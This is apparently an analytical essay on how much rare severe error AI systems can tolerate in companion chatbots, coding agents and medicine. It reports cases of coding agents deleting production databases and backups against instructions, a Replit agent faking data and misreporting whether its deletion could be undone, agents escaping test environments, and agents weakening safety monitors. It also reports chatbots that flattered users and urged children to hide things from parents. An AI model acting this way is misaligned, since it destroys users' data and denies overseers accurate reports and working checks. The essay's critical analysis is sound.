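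The app may continue under a new owner. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder offered more than $32 million for it, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), forty attorneys general warned in October that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them. Some states now have companion chatbot laws that would apply to any owner.

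### What courts have decided

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). This list of cases, published by an app maker, draws on federal dockets and attorneys general's websites. Moen counts one substantive ruling, in Garcia's case. A settlement doesn't establish the facts, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing.

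Most public knowledge of what the chatbots wrote comes from complaints, whose writers choose the worst passages. The states' strongest claim about Character.AI is that it marketed the app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes this from the states' notice to the bankruptcy court, which is not a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on the claim. Shazeer mentioned filters against encouraging self-harm in 2023, which is firmer evidence that the company knew of some risk, but it doesn't show that the company knew the filters failed.

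OpenAI now faces many similar cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints over two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. They also argue that ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion build dependence. OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family sued. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

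OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some users have used it as a companion. A product can therefore belong in this category even if its company doesn't advertise it as a companion.

### What the entertainment framing missed

When Shazeer argued for launching an AI friend before an AI doctor, he considered only the risk of false statements. But a reply can be dangerous without stating anything false, and an accuracy test wouldn't flag it. For example, a character might agree with a desperate user that nobody would miss them.

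Character.AI also didn't keep the roles of friend and doctor separate. The company had left a doctor out of its launch plans, but some of the app's characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The company still described itself as an "entertainment platform" in its bankruptcy filing.

The harm alleged in these cases also developed over long conversations, which makes a per-reply error rate misleading. Suppose a distressed user receives 200 replies a day from a character for six months, or about 36,000 in total. If one reply in 100,000 is dangerous, this user has about a 30% chance of receiving at least one.

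That calculation oversimplifies by treating each reply as independent. A language model bases each reply on the earlier conversation, so a conversation that has turned dark tends to produce more dark replies. Fewer users will therefore receive a dangerous reply than it predicts, but those who do may receive many. OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. A tester who sends one alarming message in a new conversation is therefore testing the safeguards when they work best.

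Training a chatbot to please people can make this worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable. The update had done well in the company's tests, and a small group of trial users had rated it well. Most people probably lose little when a chatbot flatters them, and some enjoy it. But someone with delusions or suicidal thoughts may need a reply that disagrees, and such people are too few to change an average rating much. The errors were also correlated, since everyone who received the update got the same overly agreeable model.

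Such failures are hard to detect from outside because the conversations are private and the user may not see a harmful reply as an error. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) alleges that some characters encouraged children to hide content from their parents.

### How a small share becomes a million people

The best-known estimate of how many chatbot users are in danger comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. JURIST describes them as people who "discuss suicide", which is broader than OpenAI's category because it would include a student who asks about suicide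 in *Hamlet*.

A product manager who looked only at typical use would miss this group, because it makes up just 0.15% of users. But if ChatGPT replied safely to 99% of the people in it, about 12,000 people a week would receive an unsafe reply. At 99.9%, about 1,200 would.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. If its method wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 ordinary users, false alarms would make up a third of the 1.2 million. The method could also miss people who only hint at their plans or never mention them. The estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Most of these people may have been suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have opened it because they had nobody else to tell.

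Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the states. If 0.15% of them were in the same position, 30,000 people would be. The true share could well be higher, because many users were young and, according to Shazeer, the app attracted lonely people. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general, 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts belonged to minors.

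### Comfort and loneliness

Many people like these products, and experiments suggest they reduce loneliness, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI) and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In another study, which lasted a week, people felt less lonely after their conversations with the companion. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

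A longer experiment was less encouraging. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Voice versions seemed to have some advantage over text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. Because everyone had a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

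The nonprofit Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and over half used one regularly. Gallup later surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026), 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which suggests that chatbots have not widely replaced friends.

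The link with loneliness in Gallup's survey has at least two plausible explanations. Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, or time with a chatbot may leave less time for friends. Both could be true of different people, and a survey that asks everyone only once can't distinguish between them.

The most striking evidence of benefit comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty of them (3%) said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If 3% of Character.AI's 20 million users had the same experience, that would be 600,000 people, far more than anyone has accused the company of harming.

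That comparison greatly overstates the chatbots' benefit. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so stopping the thoughts usually does not prevent a death. The students also judged for themselves what had helped, and there was no comparison group. A survey of current users also leaves out people who quit the app after a bad experience and anyone who died. Still, the reports are some evidence that the apps help, and a regulator who closed every companion app now would probably harm some people. Jain had the same fear for the teenagers who lost access.

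### Fiction and cause

The law normally gives fiction a good deal of protection, for good reason. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company. The parents of a 19-year-old had sued after their child died by suicide after listening to Osbourne's music. If artists had to pay damages whenever a troubled person reacted badly, few would write about despair. The same worry applies to chatbots. A character that interrupts the story with a helpline number at every mention of death would be useless for a ghost story, and most people who write ghost stories are in no danger.

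A songwriter, however, can't know who is listening. If a user plainly tells a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide, the company's software has that information before it answers. Conway's ruling left the free speech question open, but this difference seems large enough to justify a stricter standard for replies to someone in evident danger than for dark fiction in general.

It is harder for the families to show that the app caused a particular death. Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, and suicide usually has several causes. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 per 100,000. If Character.AI's 20 million users died by suicide at that rate, about 1,800 of them would die each year even if the app had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have been chatting with a character shortly before they died.

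Chat logs can show that a character encouraged a user to die, which is a severe failure whether or not it changed what the user did. Even with the logs, nobody can tell what would have happened if the character had replied well. Evidence that someone merely used an app is even weaker. JURIST notes that researchers found a Character.AI account belonging to a 15-year-old who killed two people at a Wisconsin school in 2024, but millions of teenagers had accounts.

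John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, argues against strict liability because courts see the victim but not the people an AI system has helped, so companies would withhold systems that do more good than harm. RAND raised the same concern about delaying self-driving cars, but nobody has shown that companion chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause, so McGinnis's argument depends on an unmeasured benefit. It also doesn't address negligence claims, which Garcia made too.

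Measuring the effect on deaths directly would take an enormous trial. Suppose researchers randomly assigned people to have a companion chatbot or not and followed them for a year. The table shows how many people they would need for an 80% chance of detecting an increase, if the normal rate is 9 deaths per 100,000.

| Increase in the suicide rate | Extra deaths a year among 20 million users | People needed in each group |
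|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,800 | 260,000 |
| 20% | 360 | 4.8 million |
| 5% | 90 | 70 million |

A decrease in deaths would be just as hard to detect as an increase. The experiment by Fang and colleagues had 981 participants, so it could have missed even a tenfold increase. The lack of any mention of deaths in its results or Gallup's is not reassuring.

Companies can instead test how a chatbot replies to someone in crisis, which doesn't require anyone to come to harm. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 91% of the time on a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Ordinary users would encounter fewer failures because OpenAI had picked hard cases. But 9% is a high failure rate for conversations with people who may be planning suicide. A company that wants to call its companion low-stakes should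 first have to show a far lower failure rate in conversations that run for weeks.

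## Do testing and rollback make coding a tolerant domain?

Coding tolerates errors well as long as the damage stays inside the code. A programmer can test a program before anyone depends on it, ask a colleague to review it, and go back to an earlier version if it fails. But an AI coding agent may also have access to customer databases and passwords, and none of these protections can restore a deleted database or undo the theft of a password.

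The ease of checking code also helps explain why AI became good at coding early. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the result. Coding already had good ways to catch mistakes, so models improved at it quickly.

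A careful team keeps every version of its code. An agent edits a separate copy, automatic tests check the edit, and a colleague reads it. The team then tries the new version in staging, a copy of the service with no real customers, before moving it to production, the live service. If one change in 100 has a fault, the tests catch 90% of faults, and the colleague catches half of the rest, one change in 2,000 goes live with a fault. If the team can restore the old version in five minutes, most of those faults will do little harm.

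This arrangement depends on the agent having no access to live systems or data while it works. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state says were at least 80 escapes by AI agents from testing environments. In the best-known accidents with coding agents, the agents already had access to live data and didn't need to escape.

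### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change anything. The lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

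Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, and said this "should never be possible". The agent evidently had permission to alter live data while it worked on an unfinished version, and the freeze seems to have been only an instruction, with no technical lock. Instructions are a weak safeguard even with much newer models. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions.

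The agent told Lemkin that the deletion was permanent, and he seems to have believed it. But Masad said that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click, and The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. The opposite error, falsely claiming that a backup exists, could do much more damage, so nobody should rely on an agent's word about whether its own mistake is reversible.

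PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, had a worse accident in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted as lifeof_jer, Crane says the agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups stored with it, using a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway.

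The mistake began in staging, where it should have been harmless. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes the barriers that were missing:

- The access token, a kind of password for software, had such broad permissions that the agent could reach production from staging.
- Railway's system accepted the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it.
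- The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command erased both.

The design would have broken aviation's single-failure rule whichever model gave the commands. The agent later wrote that it had guessed when it should have checked, but this is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. Crane put more blame on the surrounding systems. Most of the public detail comes from Crane, who had reason to be angry with both suppliers, but the points about tokens and backups don't depend on his motives.

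Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but PocketOS expected full reconstruction to take weeks. A small company whose case drew less public attention might have waited longer.

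The teaching platform DataTalks.Club also lost its production database to a coding agent. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* says that a Claude Code agent created duplicates by mistake, then deleted the database while trying to clean them up. The agent's user, Grigorev, managed the platform's servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from written instructions. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev upgraded to a plan with faster support. Grigorev then made changes outside the agent, adding deletion protection, keeping more backups in more places and testing every day that they could be restored.

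A human programmer with the same access could have made all three mistakes, and programmers deleted databases long before AI. This is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't make the access safer. An agent can act in seconds, before anyone can object, and a company can run dozens of agents at once. Without figures on how much agents are used, we can't tell from these incidents whether agents delete databases more often than people do.

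### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback can apply to an agent as well as a database. Some systems save checkpoints of the agent's memory and plan so that it can return to an earlier point and try again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and judged that restoring the agents' state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again after being restored.

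In one run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring a checkpoint could have erased the agent's false belief that it had asked the right person, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

Payments are harder still. Ordinary software can attach a unique key to each payment request so the bank can discard repeats. After a rollback, an agent writes its request again, perhaps with different wording or details, and the key may no longer match. Wang and colleagues note that restored agents can therefore repeat payments that have already gone through.

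Rollback also works best when someone notices the error quickly. In the 95 runs, the typical fault entered about a fifth of the way through, and its symptom appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence against the error before they failed, but in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it. Most of the runs involved research questions, not programming, and Claude did the classification. But Wang and colleagues cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs that showed the same pattern of early errors and late symptoms. A programmer who finds such an error has to discard the later work or repair it by hand.

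Rollback can't undo some harms. If an agent publishes a password along with some code, deleting the code doesn't help if someone has already copied the password. The company has to change the password, then find out whether anyone used it. If customers' addresses leak, the company has no similar fix, because it can't change them.

### What tests and reviewers miss

Tests cover only the behavior that someone thought to check. Suppose an agent builds a page where customers can look up their orders. The tests confirm that each customer sees the right order, that the total is correct and that the page loads quickly. These tests would still pass if a customer could see a stranger's order by changing one digit in the page's address. The flaw does no visible harm until someone exploits it, so it is also hard to detect.

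SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives models real problems from software projects and runs tests on their solutions. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the people who maintain such projects rejected half of the solutions that had passed the tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Most of those problems were probably not severe. A confusing variable name annoys the next programmer but doesn't expose every customer, as the order page does. Still, reviewers find many problems that tests miss. The result doesn't show how many dangerous flaws the reviewers missed, and evidence from radiology and baggage screening suggests that people are worst at spotting rare ones.

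Reviewers also have far more code to read. Infobae reported in October 2026, from a securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Even if the number of severe flaws per line had fallen by 90%, each engineer would still produce about 4.5 times as many flaws a day. An engineer who could read a day's changes in one hour in 2024 would now need 45 hours. Much of the extra code may be for experiments that never reach a customer, which would reduce the danger, but reviewers would then have to know which parts matter.

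A second model can review the first one's code without getting tired, but both may miss the same errors. Similarly, when one model writes both a program and its tests, a misunderstanding about what the customer wanted can end up in both. AI may also be weaker at deciding what to test than at passing tests. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This is only weak evidence, because designing those evaluations is much harder than writing tests for an order page.

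Coding agents can also damage the checks themselves. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Such a change might cause no immediate harm but makes later errors harder to notice.

### Success at 50%, 80% and 99%

AI has improved at coding very quickly. METR measures this progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

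A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length. A 50% success rate can be enough if a failure is obvious and costs only a few dollars of computing, because a programmer can discard the bad attempts. A company that lets an agent change a live system without review needs a much higher success rate. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more.

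METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. An early version of Claude Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at that level in May 2026, according to Blockchain News. Nobody has published a reliable horizon for 99%. METR estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which fits the rule of three. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were impossible, a perfect model would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

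METR's curve does show how steeply the horizon can fall as the required success rate rises. If h is the 50% horizon and β (beta) is how sharply success declines with length, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 15 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours would have a β of about 0.86. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes and its 99.9% horizon about 18 seconds.

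Such figures would be a poor guide to a real model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. A small improvement could therefore move a 99% horizon from 3 minutes to 30, which METR's simpler curve wouldn't predict. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates. If they double every 3.6 months, a 4-minute horizon would reach an hour in about 14 months. The barriers a company needs today may be excessive for some jobs by 2028.

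Success rates on real work are lower than METR's tests suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes gives these figures:

| Task | Finished without human help |
|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
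| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25%, August to October |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the increases don't measure ability alone. Success rate is also a poor measure of danger, as the last two rows show. When an agent can't finish a piece of code, a person usually notices and takes over, but when an agent monitoring a training run misses a problem, there may be no sign that it failed. The monitoring agent's 21% of failures could therefore do more harm than the coding agent's 75%.

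*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with the predictions of METR's trend. The predicted horizon at 80% success for the leading models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's actual horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies actual horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The prediction was derived from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But even if the gap were ten times smaller, a manager who relied on the benchmark would greatly overestimate what agents can do alone.

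### A script, a shop and a payment system

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, sorts coding jobs by how often agents make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. In *It's time to be right*, he argues that frequent mistakes are acceptable in one-off scripts, small experiments and simple interfaces, much as Karpathy exempted "vibe coding" from the march of nines. Where mistakes are rare but serious, he argues that only experts can use agents well, because someone has to understand the code well enough to review and repair it.

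Three invented jobs show how much the tolerance varies.

| | Script that sorts survey answers once | Web shop | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | The script crashes | A menu disappears | A payment fails |
| Severe error | It overwrites the only copy of the answers | Customers' addresses leak | It pays thousands of people twice |
| What tests can do | Little is needed, since the user sees the result | Catch broken pages, but not every security flaw | Catch known faults, but not every combination of events |
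| What rollback can do | Restore everything, if the script works on a copy | Restore the pages, but not privacy | Stop new errors, but not recall the money |

The script tolerates an error rate of one in ten or higher if it works on a copy, because its user can read the output and ask for another version. If it has access to the only copy of the answers, it can do permanent harm. DataTalks.Club lost its database during a similarly small job, removing duplicates.

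Most changes to the web shop tolerate errors almost as well. If a new version hides the size menu, sales fall for an hour until the owner restores the old version. The customer records need different treatment, so the owner could let an agent redesign pages freely but deny it access to the records, and pay a specialist to check any code that decides who can see an order. This would slow down only a small part of the work.

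Suppose the payment system handles 100,000 payments an hour and a faulty update repeats one in 1,000 of them, so 99.9% are still handled correctly. If the team notices after six hours, the system has made 600 extra payments, worth $48,000 at an average of $80 each. Restoring the old code takes five minutes, but recovering the money means contacting 600 people, some of whom will have spent it. Releasing the update to 1% of payments first would have cut the expected number of duplicates to six, and a daily limit on total payments could have capped the loss from a much worse fault.

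AI can still be useful in such a system. An agent can draft code and write extra tests, and people can review the result before it handles any money. Brooker recommends using ordinary software, outside the model, to enforce strict rules on what an agent's tools may do. AWS sells such tools, so Brooker has an interest in the advice. But the PocketOS accident supports it, because a token without permission to delete production data would have stopped the agent even when it guessed wrong.

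Such barriers slow work down, and a programmer who has to approve every command will soon approve them without reading. But Anthropic's data suggest that under 1% of agents' actions are irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would rarely interrupt a programmer. Irreversible actions are hard to recognise in advance, though, because a command that is harmless in staging can erase a company's records in production.

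## How should medicine weigh rare harm against better average care?

Medicine should accept an AI system that occasionally causes severe harm if it clearly prevents more harm than it causes, and if someone can find and fix the cases where it fails. The amount of evidence needed to show this depends on the job, because mistakes range from those that need only a phone call to fix to those that kill patients. This table compares five jobs.

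| Job | Severe error | Detectability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking appointments | A caller with chest pain gets an appointment next week | Low, unless someone reviews calls the same day | High for a wrong time, low for a missed heart attack |
| Screening images | A cancer goes unseen | Low until the next screening or the first symptoms | Partial, since later treatment is often harsher and less successful |
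| Advising a doctor | The doctor adopts a dangerous or incomplete plan | Fair, though a missing step is easy to overlook | High until treatment starts |
| Advising a patient | Someone who needs an ambulance stays at home | Low, because few patients can judge the advice | Often none |
| Renewing prescriptions alone | A patient keeps taking a drug that has become dangerous for them | Low until the patient falls ill | Partial, since stopping the drug may not repair the damage |

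Appointment booking has the mildest typical error, because a patient given the wrong time can call again. The severe error is booking an appointment for one of the few callers who need an ambulance. A clinic can guard against this and keep most of the benefit by transferring callers to a nurse if they mention chest pain or trouble breathing.

Some image screening already runs without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which a system looked for diabetic eye disease on its own and caught 87.2% of cases. Missing about one case in eight is much easier to tolerate if patients come back for regular checks, because the next check may catch the disease.

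### Fewer errors in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows a color-coded response. Green means no concern, and yellow comes with optional advice. A red warning blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but they can still overrule it.

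Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the clinicians. Independent physicians rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

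OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters. The raters couldn't tell which group a visit came from, however, so they could not favour either one. Two raters who saw the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error, but noisy ratings tend to hide a real difference. A bigger limitation is that patients did not clearly do better. In a follow-up call eight days later, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a gap that chance could explain.

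A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patients' health directly by counting treatment failures within 14 days among 9,691 Penda patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

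The trial provides much less evidence about rare harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, and reviewers blamed none of these events on the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that these results are not evidence of equal safety, because detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

An earlier version of the tool gave advice that was good on average but sometimes dangerous. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024. The AI's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but in 7.8% (115 visits) it included a recommendation that could harm the patient. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of those visits. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed by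 it.

The clinicians' own notes were worse, with reviewers seeing a severe or life-threatening risk in 9% of them before the AI gave any advice. The AI's advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 visits. So the tool probably did more good than harm, but by a smaller margin than the 99% suggests.

Penda's own staff had audited 100 outputs from that version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would be less than one in 1,000, so luck is a poor explanation. Either the tool's advice had changed or, more likely, the two teams judged harm differently. A hospital that reads "no unsafe outputs" in a supplier's report needs to know who judged them and by what standard.

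The newer version did better on this point, though the two measures differ. In the randomised trial, experts rated 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They judged that clinicians had reacted wrongly to 716, apparently mostly by ignoring good advice or following only part of it. Trusting the AI too little was a more common problem in these clinics than trusting it too much, which is the focus of studies of automation bias.

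### How many patients it takes to measure a rare miss

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, was ten times larger than the Kenyan trial and counted a severe error directly. Software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. They still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, according to Sánchez.

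A cancer that appears between screenings may be one that the readers missed, although some grow quickly after a scan that was correctly read as clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, with about 53,000 women in each. If AI made no difference, two such counts would typically differ by about 13 by chance, so a gap of 11 is weak evidence of improvement.

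*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.88 between the two rates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That range is compatible with anything from 35% fewer of these cancers in the AI group to 18% more. The researchers had planned from the start to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did.

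This table shows how many people a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

| Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Cancers between screenings fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, as in MASAI | 590,000 |
| A severe harm rises from 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
| A severe harm rises from 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 2.4 million |

The MASAI trial would have needed to be 11 times larger to confirm the improvement it appeared to find. Few medical trials are close to that size, so most hospitals will have to approve AI systems without direct proof about their rarest harms.

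In MASAI, sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant gain. That gain comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, and some of those may have been too slow-growing ever to hurt anyone. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Even so, it is among the best evidence for medical AI, because screening with AI found more cancers, showed no sign of missing more, and left scarce radiologists with much less work.

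### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Severe errors in medical advice are often omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, NOHARM, that tests for them. It has 100 cases based on real requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, plus ten reworded variants of each. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm would follow from taking a wrong one or skipping a right one. An action counted as severe only if all three of its raters said so.

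The updated benchmark, with tests from 2026, covers 20 recent language models and four medical tools that search the literature before they answer. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. The medical tools did best. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had reacted dangerously to an infusion and wanted the next dose. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling it and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the dose with precautions. A doctor might well question Gemini's answer because it states the risky step. An answer that omits an urgent test gives the doctor no such step to question.

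Average accuracy can miss omissions. A plan with four sensible steps scores 100% even when it lacks a fifth step that would have saved the patient's life.

The NOHARM percentages are not rates of real injuries. The researchers chose the cases for their clinical significance, and the strict automatic grader often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions were of counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without help. However, *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Its six models had average scores between 0.79 and 2.28 for harm by omission, and none scored above 0.61 for harmful recommendations. Claude Opus gave those scores and was also one of the six models. That is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it hardly explains a pattern in all six.

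Narrow instructions can make omissions much more common. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models mentioned the emergency nearly every time when asked to report everything significant. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

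A radiologist who reported the nodule but left out the collapsed lung would be negligent, whatever the referral form had asked, so the models' instructions don't excuse the same omission. Radiologists do make this kind of mistake. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. The AI test scenarios were artificial, the four models are no longer the newest, and one leading model in a wider set of seven reliably reported the emergencies. Still, a hospital that tests an AI system only on the job it was bought for would not find out if the system failed to report other emergencies.

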